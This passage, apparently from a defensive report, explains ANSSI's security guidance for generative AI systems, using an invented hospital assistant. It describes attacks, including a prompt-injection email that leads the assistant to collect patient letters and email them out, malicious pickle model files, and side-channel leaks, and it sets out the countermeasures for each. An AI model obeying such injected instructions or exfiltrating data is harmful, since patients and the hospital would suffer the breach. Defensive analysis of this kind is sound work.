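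An appendix contains thirteen self-assessment questions for the person in charge. Several cover matters that a technical team could easily miss, such as the financial health of suppliers, whether the organisation can get its data back from a provider and how long the transfer would take, and whether a malfunction of the AI could endanger the organisation. Others cover the system's purpose, the law, who has access at each stage, and whether the model needs to stay confidential. A small organisation could work through the list in an afternoon, and even a "don't know" is a useful result. But the questions don't rank the problems, so a manager can't use them to decide which to fix first.

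The most important advice is to match the system's autonomy to the risk analysis, the needs of the business and how critical its actions are, with a person approving actions where necessary. This rule works whatever the cause of a bad output, since someone who checks an email before it is sent can stop one that an attacker planted or one that the model got wrong. The co-signers make the same point about hallucinations. However, they give no scale of autonomy and no threshold above which a person must approve actions. Approval also depends on the person paying attention, and the co-signers include over-reliance on automation among their risk scenarios.

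The documents also differ on how strictly to limit automation. Under R9 of the 2024 guide, an AI system must not be able to carry out critical actions automatically, such as bank transactions or the creation of privileged users. The joint checklist only advises organisations to "limit" such automation, while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists "prohibiting" it among the joint recommendations. The Canadian page may follow an earlier draft. R9 is the better rule for an organisation that wants a clear limit.

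### The EBIOS Risk Manager method

The 2024 guide suggests analysing risks with EBIOS Risk Manager, a general method for digital risks that predates the current interest in generative AI. The current edition, ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024), is in French. The English translation, ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), is older but has the same five workshops and basic scales. The workshops take roughly three to seven days of meetings in total, not counting preparation and writing up.

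In the first workshop, managers, business teams and security staff define the system, its purpose and the events they fear. They also check the system against a baseline of ordinary security rules. If the gaps are too large, ANSSI recommends stopping to fix them, since there is little point in studying sophisticated attacks on a system that is open to common ones. The second workshop pairs possible attackers with their aims. In the third, the team sketches the routes each attacker might take, including through suppliers, and in the fourth it works out the technical steps. The fifth is for choosing measures and deciding which remaining risks to accept.

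The team rates each scenario for severity and likelihood. Severity runs from G1 (minor) to G4 (critical), where the organisation may not survive or people may be seriously harmed. Likelihood runs from V1 (rather unlikely) to V4 (nearly certain). This rating reflects how likely the attacker would be to succeed, or how feasible the attack is, rather than how many attacks to expect in a year. The two ratings together give a risk level. A low risk is acceptable as it is, and a moderate one is tolerable under control. A high risk is unacceptable, so the organisation must reduce it quickly or give up all or part of the activity.

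### A hospital assistant

This example uses an invented hospital, and all its ratings are illustrative. The hospital's AI assistant answers staff questions using internal documents. The hospital rents the model from an outside company and runs everything else itself. The document database holds treatment protocols, staff notices and patients' letters, including referral letters from outside doctors, which clerks file as they arrive. The assistant can open every document, whoever is asking, and can send emails without anyone's approval.

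In Workshop 1, the team identifies three feared events. Patient files could leak to outsiders, which it rates G3 because the hospital would overcome the legal and human consequences only with serious difficulty. Staff could follow a falsified dosage protocol, which it rates G4 because patients could die. The assistant could be unavailable for several days, which it rates G2. Doctors and nurses should take part in these ratings, since an engineer may not know which protocols staff apply from memory and which they look up every time.

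Four severity levels are enough for a single hospital. The method sheets that accompany ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019) include a fifth, G5, for catastrophes that reach beyond the organisation, such as a health crisis. If every hospital in the country used the same assistant, the falsified protocol might be rated G5.

*Workshop 2.* ANSSI lists eight attacker profiles, from states to amateurs, and the team considers each one's motivation, resources and recent activity. The team keeps three pairs of attacker and goal: criminals who want to steal patient files for extortion, criminals who want to stop a service until someone pays, and a vengeful employee who wants to harm the hospital. The employee has few technical means but knows the hospital's systems.

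*Workshop 3.* The criminals' easiest way to the files is a referral letter, because anyone can send one. To stop the service, they could attack the company that supplies the model. The method scores such partners by multiplying the hospital's dependence on the company by the company's access to the hospital's systems, then dividing by the product of the company's security maturity and its trustworthiness. With ratings of 4, 2, 3 and 2, the score is 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.3. In ANSSI's worked example, which concerns a fictitious vaccine maker, the "control zone" begins at 0.9 and the danger zone at 2.5. By those thresholds, this supplier needs attention but isn't an emergency.

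In Workshop 4, the team breaks the first scenario into steps and rates each one. The criminals get a letter with hidden instructions into the database (V4, since the clerks file everything). A member of staff asks a question that brings up the letter (V3). The model follows the instructions and gathers patient files (V3). The assistant emails them to the criminals (V4, since nothing prevents it). The attack needs every step, so the team gives the whole scenario the lowest of these ratings, V3.

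The employee can already edit protocols (V4) and would probably get a false dose past colleagues (V3), but a nurse or pharmacist might well notice it before it reached a patient (V2). The team therefore rates this scenario V2. It has no technical details about the attack on the supplier, so it estimates V2 directly, which the method allows but which is less precise.

*Workshop 5.* The organisation sets its own thresholds. This hospital adds the two numbers and treats 6 or more as high, 4 or 5 as moderate, and anything less as low. It then chooses its measures and rates the scenarios again.

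| Scenario | First rating | Main measures | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trapped referral letter makes the assistant email patient files to criminals | G3, V3: high | The user approves every email; the assistant searches only files that the user may open | G3, V2: moderate |
| An employee falsifies a dosage protocol | G4, V2: high | Two people approve each change; answers link to the signed original | G4, V1: moderate |
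| Criminals stop the model supplier's service for several days | G2, V2: moderate | Staff can fall back on an ordinary document search and practise using it | G1, V2: low |

The first two sets of measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't reduce its severity. The fallback reduces the severity, since an attack on the supplier would affect the hospital less, but leaves the supplier as easy to attack as before. In the first scenario, approval lowers the likelihood of the last step from V4 to V2, and so lowers that of the whole chain. The team does not go down to V1, because a busy nurse may approve an email without reading it. V1 would be reasonable if the hospital stopped the assistant from writing to outside addresses. Management decides whether the convenience of keeping that ability is worth the extra risk.

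The second ratings are only a forecast until the measures are in place. ANSSI warns that counting planned measures too early makes the current risk look smaller than it is. The hospital must also name a person who accepts the remaining risks. In ANSSI's vaccine example, management accepts one high risk because its IT provider resists the security measures, and considers buying a stake in the provider or replacing it. A hospital could hardly buy a stake in a large AI company, so it should settle its security demands before signing the contract.

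The three scenarios leave out a simpler way for a wrong dose to reach a patient, which is that the model makes one up. R2 covers "incorrect or malicious responses", but the scenario workshops of EBIOS Risk Manager deal with deliberate attacks, and the method leaves accidents to the baseline of standard rules. This works for fires and power cuts, which have long had good rules, but less well for invented answers. The 2024 edition partly addresses the problem, since a team may give an accidental risk a quick likelihood rating and add it to the same grid. The hospital should do this, because its G4 event can happen without a vengeful employee. The two-person check on protocols would not prevent an invented dose, although the link to the signed original would help.

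### Guessed likelihoods and changing models

The ratings are less certain than they look. ANSSI lets expert judgement or a set of metrics determine the likelihood of each step, and experts have few past attacks on AI systems to go on. A small disagreement over a rating can change the decision. If the hospital's team had rated the trapped letter V2 instead of V3, the risk would have been moderate from the start, and the email approval could have waited for years.

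Combining the steps adds another error. If each of the four steps in that attack independently had a 70% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), yet the lowest-rating rule would rate it as likely as any single step. This errs on the side of caution, but it overstates the likelihood of long attacks more than that of short ones.

Expert judgement can also go out of date. In February 2025, ANSSI and its partners judged that poisoning takes significant effort, citing developers' improving practices. A year later, ANSSI's threat synthesis cited the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model. Filtering may still stop most attempts, but a team that had rated poisoning V1 based on the 2025 document should have reassessed that rating after the synthesis.

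The exercise is still useful because the ratings serve mainly to rank risks, which a team can often do without knowing the true probabilities. ANSSI also recommends keeping a written justification for the ratings, so that the next team can see which assumption has failed. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA break down the technical ease of an attack into time, resources, expertise, knowledge of the system and access to it, which gives people more specific points to debate. Better still, the hospital can replace some of the guesses with measurements. It could file fifty letters containing harmless planted instructions in a test copy of the database and count how often the assistant follows them.

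That count would hold only for the model tested. The supplier may install a new version next month, the hospital may connect the assistant to its appointment system, and clerks add documents every day. ANSSI therefore recommends regular review. For the formal approval of an information system, the usual cycle is one year for the technical scenarios and three years for the whole study. A major event, such as a new threat or a significant change to the system, should prompt an earlier update. In the 2024 edition, ANSSI adds permanent monitoring and suggests dividing it between departments, with lawyers following changes in the law and IT staff following new vulnerabilities. For AI in particular, the 2024 guide advises reconsidering access rights each time someone retrains the model.

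The yearly cycle is too slow by itself. In February 2026 ANSSI still judged the search for unknown software flaws to be mostly beyond AI models, but by May its director general was telling deputies that AI made vulnerabilities easier to find. A hospital that had reviewed its scenarios in March, using the February view, would not have been due for another review until the following March. It would therefore have to rely mainly on the updates after major events. These suit organisations that control their own model and know when it changes, but an organisation that rents one may not find out. Even if it does, it can't tell from a version number whether the change is "significant", because a minor update may make the model more likely to obey a hidden instruction. The hospital would do better to decide in advance what reopens the analysis: any new model version, any new connection, any new kind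 of document, and any action that the assistant may newly take without approval. It should require the supplier to announce new versions, and run the fifty letters again before switching to one.

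## Building, training and deploying the system

In recommendation R1 of its 2024 guide, ANSSI asks for security measures during training, deployment and production, in addition to the baseline that any business application needs. A hospital that rents a trained model can leave the training data to its supplier, but it still has to choose a host, control who can change the system and protect its own documents.

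ANSSI's 35 recommendations mostly describe the result it wants, and Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) turns them into tasks. Its twenty contributors work mostly for large companies, such as BNP Paribas, EDF, Renault and La Poste, or for consultancies. Under R1, for example, the guide adds that someone must assess prototypes before they go into production. This is sensible because teams often build a pilot in a hurry, with broad access to real data, and then keep it. For several recommendations, the guide also gives a fallback for organisations that can't implement the full version.

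### Deciding what the model may learn

Under R7, the organisation lists every data set the system will use in each phase, including test sets, the document database, users' queries and the model's replies. The main danger is *regurgitation*, when a model's answer reproduces something close to its training data. ANSSI advises assuming that anyone who can use a trained model could access its training data, and it considers the model as sensitive as that data. If a model was trained on patient files, for example, copying it to a laptop should need the same permission as copying the files.

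Suppose the invented hospital now wants to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further, on its own documents. Three groups of staff will use it, and each may open different documents:

| Documents | Number | Clinicians | Human resources | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and notices | 10,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Patients' letters | 40,000 | yes | no | no |
| Disciplinary files | 600 | no | yes | no |
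| Supplier contracts | 2,000 | no | no | yes |

R18 allows training only on data that the users may legitimately see. All three groups will query the same model, so it can be trained only on the protocols and notices, which are 10,000 of the 52,600 documents, or 19%.

If the hospital trained the model on everything, it could not enforce the table afterwards. Training on one disciplinary file slightly changes a very large number of weights, and the next document changes the same weights again. No separate part of the finished model holds the file, so the hospital cannot block access to it when a finance clerk sends a query. The hospital could instruct the model to keep disciplinary matters from finance staff, but the model would still contain the information, and a cleverly worded question might extract it.

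The hospital can enforce the table if it leaves the restricted documents in the database. If the finance clerk asks whether a colleague has ever received a warning, the system looks up the clerk's group, searches only the documents that finance may open, and sends the results to the model. The disciplinary file never reaches the model, so no wording of the question can extract it. If the clerk later moves to human resources, an administrator changes one entry and the new rule applies from the next search. Deleting an expired warning is just as easy. If the model had been trained on the files, either change would require training a new one.

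ANSSI notes under R8 that access management options vary between database tools. The labels also have to stay correct when someone copies documents in.

Retraining can undo these access restrictions. If a human resources manager asks about a disciplinary file, the system may store the question and the reply. If the hospital later fine-tunes the model on stored conversations, the file's contents would end up in the weights, where all three groups could reach them. ANSSI therefore wants the organisation to decide in advance when it will retrain and on which data.

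Campus Cyber suggests using two smaller models, one trained on sensitive data and one on public data, and choosing between them according to the user. It warns that smaller models may perform worse. The approach also works only for broad groups of users. A hospital would restrict each patient's letters to the staff treating that patient, and it can't train a separate model for every patient.

Removing names from data before training protects people only partly. ANSSI warns that attackers can re-identify people by combining anonymised data with other sources. For example, a letter that mentions a rare disease and a small village may identify the patient even without a name.

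Campus Cyber also proposes *differential privacy*, which adds controlled noise so that no single record makes much difference to the result. In its simplest form, a training procedure M satisfies the definition if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including one patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The method protects single records, but it does not hide a fact that appears in hundreds of them, and it can't give the finance and human resources departments different access.

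An auditor can test the access rules with three accounts and a few planted documents, each containing an invented name and open to only one group. If the system reveals a name to a user from another group, the rules don't work. The auditor should also ask which data sets went into the current model. Without an answer, the hospital can't show that it followed R18.

### Choosing a host

Whoever runs the servers could read the queries, copy the weights or alter the training data, and so could another customer of the same cloud if the host separates its customers badly. ANSSI recommends hosting that matches the project's security needs in all three phases (R11), and insists on this most for training. An organisation that hands training to a contractor should require strong encryption, separation from other customers, and secure deletion before anyone else uses the same machines. Campus Cyber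 suggests analysing the hosting risks separately for each phase, then comparing security needs with costs.

R14 covers public clouds, which ANSSI defines as internet-based hosting shared by several customers. ANSSI recommends a SecNumCloud offering when the data are sensitive, when the AI system has a critical effect on the business, or when the organisation doesn't trust the users. The last condition matters for a public chatbot, even one that holds no sensitive data. Strangers can attack it at any time, and a well-built host limits how far a successful attack spreads. The hospital meets the first two conditions.

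The choice is now a legal duty for part of the state, though R14 remains advice for other organisations. On 17 April 2026 a decree took effect on the particularly sensitive data that state administrations, their operators and certain public interest groups entrust to private cloud providers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*, it implements article 31 of the 2024 SREN law on regulating the digital space. In August a prime ministerial order made version 3.2 of SecNumCloud compulsory for hosting the state's most sensitive data with such providers (Boero, 2026, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*).

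### What SecNumCloud demands

A provider seeking the SecNumCloud qualification has its offer evaluated by a centre that ANSSI has approved. According to ANSSI's *Pourquoi et comment être qualifié SecNumCloud ?*, every type of cloud service is eligible, from bare infrastructure to finished software. LSTI, one of the approved centres, says in *What is the SecNumCloud Qualification?* that the requirements are technical, organisational and legal, with security processes based on the international standard ISO/IEC 27001.

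Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes the SecNumCloud requirements from a qualified provider's point of view. ANSSI examines who the administrators are and where they work, whether they use dedicated and isolated workstations, how the provider uses subcontractors and how it handles incidents. The service must operate under European law and be protected against foreign laws that apply across borders. Evaluators return every year and carry out a full review every three years. Mondaq, a platform for legal commentary, also lists strict limits on shareholding and governance. A host certified only under HDS, the French certification for health data, has not shown that it meets these limits or that it is protected against foreign law.

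The contract must also contain a reversibility clause that lets the customer recover all its data, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. For an AI system, the clause should ideally name the fine-tuned weights and the document index, as well as the original files, as data the customer can recover.

The qualification covers only the host, so a hospital's badly designed AI assistant could run on a qualified cloud and still email patient files to criminals.

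### Which AI services held the qualification in 2026

Providers obtained qualification for AI infrastructure before the AI services that run on it. In October 2026, Orange Business obtained its second qualification, for a cloud that includes servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud* reports that each customer gets physically separate resources across two data centres, in Val-de-Reuil and Chartres. Customers can train and run models there, but must provide the models and secure what they install.

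Cloud Temple, a French provider, rents out GPUs and sells access to ready-to-use language models. It says the language model service runs on SecNumCloud-qualified infrastructure, but this does not mean that the service itself is qualified. ANSSI's qualification decisions for the company cover its Secure Temple infrastructure offer and its OpenShift platform for running applications (ANSSI, 2025; ANSSI, 2025).

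The French provider NumSpot comes closer to offering a qualified AI service. Its infrastructure obtained SecNumCloud qualification at about the same time as an OVHcloud public cloud offer, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026). Two weeks later, NumSpot launched a managed service with the French AI company Mistral. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI s'allie à NumSpot pour proposer une IA hébergée en France* reports that NumSpot runs the GPUs, storage, monitoring, updates and security, so customers only use the models. Boero's *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the two companies were just starting the SecNumCloud process for this service when it launched.

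ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) qualifies the infrastructure, platform and container services of S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence company Thales, for three years from 17 December 2025. A service outside those three categories would need its own decision, so buyers should check that the decision names the service on their invoice.

### Cost, performance and sovereignty

In an answer to a deputy published by the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that a qualified cloud secures the state's data and keeps the operator beyond the reach of extraterritorial laws. Such laws can oblige a company to hand over data it stores in another country. Encrypting stored files helps less with AI than with a simple archive, because the model normally has to process the text unencrypted. Cloud Temple argued to an Assemblée nationale committee that security budgets never grow as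 fast as the threat, so providers have to build security in from the start and on an industrial scale. Cloud Temple has an obvious interest in this argument, since it had qualified its whole catalogue or was trying to, but a small hospital couldn't hire the same security staff itself.

Qualification is expensive. Cloud Temple (2022) put its first one at several years' work and 7 million euros. Spread over a hundred customers, that would be 70,000 euros each, not counting the cost of annual audits. Qualification also keeps the market small. France had nine qualified providers in mid-2025, according to TelcoTitans' *Chief Trust Officer on Orange Business' 'gold' standard for secure cloud services*. But the market is growing. Ducellier (2026) reports in *Le cloud privé de Free Pro obtient la qualification SecNumCloud 3.2* that Free Pro, a business subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, qualified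 a private cloud in December 2026.

Performance is the usual argument for an American host. A qualified provider can run a model only if the model's owner agrees to supply it, so an organisation that wants a model sold only through its maker's own service may have to choose between the model and SecNumCloud. The Health Data Hub, the national platform for health research data, chose a non-European host known for its performance, but the choice slowed the platform's deployment. Under the SREN law, it was due to move to a qualified host by the end of 2026, according to Mondaq.

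The state's spending suggests that French providers still need to catch up. According to *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance* (Loupia, 2026), the state has given 20 million euros to a consortium of Cloud Temple, Thales, Bull, the software company Vates and the research body CEA, which must build a French cloud and AI offering for sensitive data by the end of 2028.

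Thales owns S3NS, which works in partnership with Google Cloud and advertises immunity from non-European extraterritorial laws. ANSSI agrees on the main point, attesting in its decision that the service offers protection against non-European law. But if Google stopped supplying updates, S3NS would presumably have trouble keeping its service current and secure. A customer who fears a foreign court order can be fairly satisfied with this compromise, but not one who fears a break with American suppliers.

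Campus Cyber recommends SecNumCloud "if possible" and otherwise several clouds, chosen by the sensitivity of each use. This works well for a company that keeps its sensitive data on a qualified cloud and runs a public chatbot elsewhere. But if it also allows patient files to be put on an unqualified cloud because the qualified one costs too much, R14 has little effect.

### Keeping the environments apart

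Data scientists need to install tools, try out downloads and change things often, while a production system needs few changes and only a few people able to make them. If the two environments share a network or an administrator's password, an attacker who breaks into the development machines can alter a model before it is deployed to users, or use the shared access to enter the production system directly.

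ANSSI asks for a separate environment for each phase, with its own network, servers, storage and accounts (R12). For storage, it accepts logical separation as a minimum, where environments share disks but software keeps their data apart. Under R10, the organisation must define which operations are privileged, such as retraining, changing a data set, connecting a new application or moving to another host, and who approves them. Administrators carry out these operations from dedicated accounts and workstations, with temporary access tokens so that a stolen token soon stops working. The development environment gets the same security as production, because whatever gets into the model there will later run in production.

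R5 applies the same thinking to the code through DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into development and release. Developers sign their code, use multi-factor authentication to access it, and keep passwords and keys out of the source files. Automatic tools examine the code both as written and as it runs. Campus Cyber adds training for data scientists, who often come from statistics and may never have worked this way.

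The isolation is costly mainly because of the GPUs. If the hospital fine-tunes its model two days a month, GPUs reserved for training sit idle about 93% of the time. All the contributors to Campus Cyber's guide have difficulty getting access to GPUs in their organisations, and they consider system-level isolation within a corporate group impossible at current GPU costs. They all have difficulty with physically separate storage too.

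The alternatives they list are renting cloud computing time for GPU work, logical separation for storage, and differential privacy. Renting is a reasonable answer, and ANSSI gives the example of training in a public cloud and running the system locally, provided the host is suitable for the training data. Differential privacy is a poor substitute because it limits what a model reveals about individual records but does not stop an intruder from moving between two environments on the same server.

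Campus Cyber also proposes an experimental environment without role restrictions, which gives data scientists the freedom they want. Business data are forbidden there, so there is little to steal.

An auditor can fairly easily find a lack of separation between the development and production environments by trying a development account in production, then looking for network routes and shared disks between the two. Other warning signs are a password in the source code, a retraining run that nobody approved, and an administrator who reads email on the machine that controls the model.

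GPUs also need separation from other applications. While a model is running, the GPU's memory holds weights, queries and partly finished answers, and another program on the same GPU might read what is left behind. Under R16, the AI system gets its own GPUs, which several models may share if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. Where several virtual machines run on one server, the organisation should dedicate that server's virtualisation software to the AI system, or at least use an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each virtual machine can reach.

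Campus Cyber reads R16 more strictly, calling for dedicated cards for each use of AI, with shared cards as the fallback. ANSSI's own text is cheaper to follow, because a hospital could run an assistant for protocols and another for public notices on the same cards, provided it secured both to the level the protocols need. An auditor can compare the list of programs using each card with the programs' sensitivity levels.

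### Model files that run code

Nearly every AI project relies on third-party components. R3 covers software libraries and modules, and R4 covers external data. Under both, the organisation lists the items and judges how far it trusts each one. For each library, Campus Cyber asks the organisation to record the version, the function and the reason for choosing it, possibly in a component list designed for AI, and to monitor known vulnerabilities. For data, it includes a check for hidden instructions meant to divert the model. It acknowledges that the origin of external data can be very hard to establish, particularly when AI may have generated the data.

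A downloaded model needs special care because opening a file in some formats can run an attacker's program. R6 singles out *pickle*, the standard way to save an object in Python, the most common programming language in AI. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when someone opens the file. One instruction fetches a function by name from the software on the computer, and another calls that function with values stored in the file. Normal model files need these instructions to reassemble their weights.

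An attacker can create a model file that calls the function for running system commands and passes it a command such as "download this program and start it". The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has queried the model, and with all the rights of the person who opened the file. The file can then load a working model, so the victim notices nothing.

*Safetensors*, the format ANSSI recommends, stores only data. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The weights come after the header. A program that opens the file only reads its contents into memory, so it treats any command an attacker has inserted as data and does not run it.

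No file format makes a poisoned model safe, because the bad behaviour is in its weights. Some models also come with separate Python scripts, which can be as dangerous as a pickle file.

Switching to safetensors takes little effort for models already available in that format. Converting any other model requires opening its pickle file once, preferably on a disposable machine with no network connection and no valuable data. Campus Cyber recommends a list of permitted formats and a scan for anything else. The scan must check the files' contents, because a pickle file can have any name. An auditor who found a pickle file on a production server could conclude from that alone that the organisation had not applied R6.

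### Detecting changes to data and models

R19 and R20 deal with attackers who alter the training data or the finished model. The usual defence is a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. With a method such as SHA-256, changing a single digit among billions of weights gives a completely different fingerprint. The organisation records the hash when it approves a file and computes it again before each use. It should store the record separately from the file or sign it with a secret key, because an attacker who can replace both the file and its fingerprint will pass the check.

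Hashing a 100-gigabyte file takes only minutes, so the work is mostly organisational. Someone must approve each version, keep the records and respond to mismatches. R20 extends the checks to scripts and programs, since a changed script can do as much harm as changed weights. Campus Cyber adds version control for models and data sets, and tools that block changes to the files.

A hash shows only that a file has not changed since approval. If the training data already contained poisoned documents when the organisation approved it, every later check would succeed. Selecting the data carefully under R4 is therefore at least as important as checking hashes, and much harder.

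These checks would not work on a model that keeps learning from its users, since its weights would change constantly. In R21, ANSSI strongly advises against retraining in production. In *online learning*, the model learns from queries as they arrive. A group of hostile users could therefore teach it false answers, and nobody would test the result before other users saw it. ANSSI prefers separate retraining on selected and tested data, either at fixed intervals such as every month, when performance falls below a threshold, or on demand. Each new version then goes through all three phases again, and Campus Cyber requires a person to validate it before release.

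The drawback is that the model's knowledge becomes outdated. This hardly matters for most of the hospital's needs, because the hospital can add a new protocol to the document database the same day without retraining the model. An auditor can check R20 and R21 together by comparing the hash of the running model with that of the last approved version. If the hashes differ, someone has either retrained the model in place or tampered with it.

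### Putting the system into service

Specialists should audit the system's security before release. An attacker who controls the automated chain that installs new versions can replace the model without breaking into anything else. In R22, ANSSI therefore recommends operating this chain from a separate administration network and well-protected workstations, so a developer should not be able to send a new model into production from an ordinary office laptop. Campus Cyber adds that organisations should regularly rebuild the chain from scratch to remove anything an intruder has left there.

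A system open to the internet also needs the gateway described in R13. Visitors connect to an intermediate server, called a reverse proxy, which passes their requests on. One firewall filters traffic before the proxy, and a second filters it before the AI system. ANSSI advises against running these protections as virtual machines on the same server, where one flaw could disable several of them. The AI system also should not check passwords against the organisation's internal directory, so that a password stolen from the chatbot can't be used to enter the internal network. This means users need one more account. An auditor can test the gateway by scanning the organisation's addresses from outside. If the AI server responds directly, the gateway is missing or misconfigured.

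Even with all this in place, an eavesdropper may learn something from encrypted answers. R17 concerns *side channels*, such as timing or energy use, which reveal information indirectly. Many assistants send their reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the text but usually leaves the size of each message visible. Suppose the hospital's assistant sends "The result is positive" in four pieces, which are 3, 7, 3 and 9 characters long, including spaces. An attacker who sees many such sequences can use a language model to guess which sentences fit them, and longer replies give more clues. In this example, the attacker might guess that the reply is about a test result but could not tell whether it is "positive" or "negative", because the two words have the same length.

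Campus Cyber proposes adding random lengths to the pieces of a reply, grouping several pieces together, and running dummy operations to confuse anyone measuring the computer. It warns that measures against side channels remain complex and expensive. Grouping looks like an exception, because the hospital could send a paragraph at a time, or the whole reply at once, and users would only wait a little longer for the first words. An auditor can test for the leak by recording the encrypted traffic while the assistant gives a known answer, then checking whether the message sizes follow the lengths of the words.

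### How much of this organisations apply

Neither ANSSI's guide nor Campus Cyber's gives a figure for how many organisations follow the recommendations. The best evidence in either is what Campus Cyber's contributors report about their own employers. These employers include banks, an electricity company and a defence manufacturer. They have more money and security staff than most French organisations, but they still can't fully separate their environments. Smaller organisations that train their own models are unlikely to do better.

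The same evidence suggests starting with measures that need discipline but little equipment: banning pickle files, recording hashes, filtering searches by user and refusing to retrain in production. The contributors report no comparable obstacle to these, so an organisation that can't afford separate GPUs has no similar reason to skip them.

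## Running the system and handling an incident

In production, an AI system processes unchecked material, and if it has plugins, it can act on it. Most of ANSSI's recommendations for this phase are meant to limit the damage when the model produces something harmful, whether or not an attacker caused it. The most important ones concern what the system may do without human approval.

### Which actions need a person

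R9 bans critical actions without human intervention, partly because language models can be unreliable even when nobody is attacking them. Most can answer the same query differently from one time to the next, and they sometimes invent things. ANSSI counts as critical both business actions (bank transactions, publishing content, anything with a physical effect on people) and changes to infrastructure, such as reconfiguring the network. Someone has to approve these, for example on a screen. ANSSI cites firewall rules as something not to automate. A wrong rule could cut a hospital's laboratory off from its wards, or expose it to the internet, possibly for months before staff noticed.

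R27 depends on where the input came from. ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions when an AI system takes them in response to uncontrolled content, such as an email or a web page. Adding a calendar entry is hardly critical, so R9 would allow it, but R27 applies if the request arrived in an outside email. The invented hospital from the earlier examples could combine the two rules like this:

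| | Input the hospital controls | Emails, web pages and other outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Minor action, such as a calendar entry | Automatic | Automatic only if staff can easily undo it |
| Critical action, such as a payment | A person approves | A person approves after reading the original message |

The person approving a payment needs to see the original because an attacker who can influence the AI's action can also influence its summary.

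Approval works only when there are few requests. If the hospital's assistant drafts 400 emails a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, the staff spend 100 minutes a day in total, which is tolerable. If they must also approve every search and calendar entry, bringing the total to 4,000, the checks take almost 17 hours a day. People will start clicking "approve" without reading, and the emails that matter will get no more attention than the calendar entries. It is safer to ask for approval rarely and to remove powers that the assistant doesn't need.

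### Filters, connections and isolation

R25 covers filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Input filters block malicious queries and those with no business purpose, such as a request for an HR assistant to write software. Output filters remove details about the model and any information the organisation has defined as sensitive, such as personal details or project references.

ANSSI also recommends a maximum length for answers. If a patient's letter has 2,000 characters and the limit is 4,000, an attacker who wants all 40,000 letters in the hospital's database needs at least 20,000 answers, which somebody has a fair chance of noticing. The limit should cover emails and attachments as well as answers on the screen, or the attacker can have the letters sent in bulk. Users should receive plain text only, without the probability scores that some models give with their answers, because an attacker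 may be able to compare scores to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

R26 deals with connections to other applications. The organisation documents and approves each connection, filters and encrypts the traffic, and logs it. Both sides must prove their identity, and the receiving application must separately check what the request is allowed to do. This second check is easy to leave out, but it is needed because an assistant can present valid credentials and still request a file that its user is not allowed to open.

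Under R28, the AI system gets its own network zone so that an attacker who takes it over can't move freely to other applications. ANSSI lets the organisation choose the degree of separation based on the use and how critical it is. Isolation doesn't prevent misuse of the connections that remain open, so R26 and R28 are only effective together.

For a service open to the public, R33 also calls for a model trained only on public data, a login for users, analysis of every query, checks on answers before users see them, protection of users' conversation histories, and defences against floods of traffic. Logging in is inconvenient for people who use a chatbot to check visiting hours, but without a login the hospital would struggle to block an abusive user.

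The checks on answers are harder to reconcile with R9, which lists publishing content as a critical action. Nobody can approve every reply from a busy chatbot by hand, so the check has to be automatic, and automatic checks miss things. A public chatbot should therefore have no access to secrets and be unable to take important actions.

### One email through the assistant

Suppose the hospital connects its assistant to staff mailboxes, so that it can read and send mail as well as search documents. A criminal emails the cardiology office what looks like a routine question about an appointment. Like the referral letter in the risk analysis, the email contains an indirect prompt injection, instructing the model to collect patients' letters and send them to an outside address. A secretary triggers it when she asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

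*The email enters the system.* An input filter under R25 might catch it and warn the secretary, who then deals with the message herself. ANSSI describes this filter as one for malicious *user queries*, and the secretary's query is harmless, so a hospital that followed the wording literally would check her request and let the email through unexamined. The hospital has to filter everything that reaches the model. If the filter misses the email, the model receives the criminal's text together with the secretary's request.

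*The model processes the text.* The hospital can tell the model to treat emails only as information. This helps, but none of ANSSI's recommendations stops the attack reliably at this step. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes an instruction to a language model as more of a suggestion. If the model follows the criminal's text, its next output is a request to search for patients' letters.

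*The system receives the search request.* Ordinary software runs the model's requests, and it can track whether the conversation includes an outside email. Under R27, the hospital can set this software to refuse the search, because summarising mail doesn't require one. NCC Group recommends the same design, which changes the functions available to the model according to the kind of data it is processing. If the hospital hasn't built this, the authorisation check in R26 still limits the search to letters the secretary may open, perhaps 3,000 cardiology letters. If that check is missing too, the search covers all 40,000 letters.

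*The model writes an email to the criminal.* An output filter can look for patients' details and block an unusually large message. It will probably recognise a list of names and dates of birth, but it may miss a letter that describes a patient without either, leaving the email ready to send.

*The assistant is about to send the email.* Under R27 it can't do so alone, so the secretary sees a draft she never asked for, addressed to a stranger, with patients' letters attached. She will most likely stop it. If she approves it without looking, or if the hospital allows automatic sending, a fixed list of permitted recipients would still block the address. ANSSI doesn't ask for such a list, but the hospital could easily add one. The guide offers no way to recover the letters once they are sent.

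Isolation under R28 would not have helped, since mail is one of the assistant's approved connections. It would have mattered if the criminal had exploited a flaw in the mail plugin to get into the appointment system.

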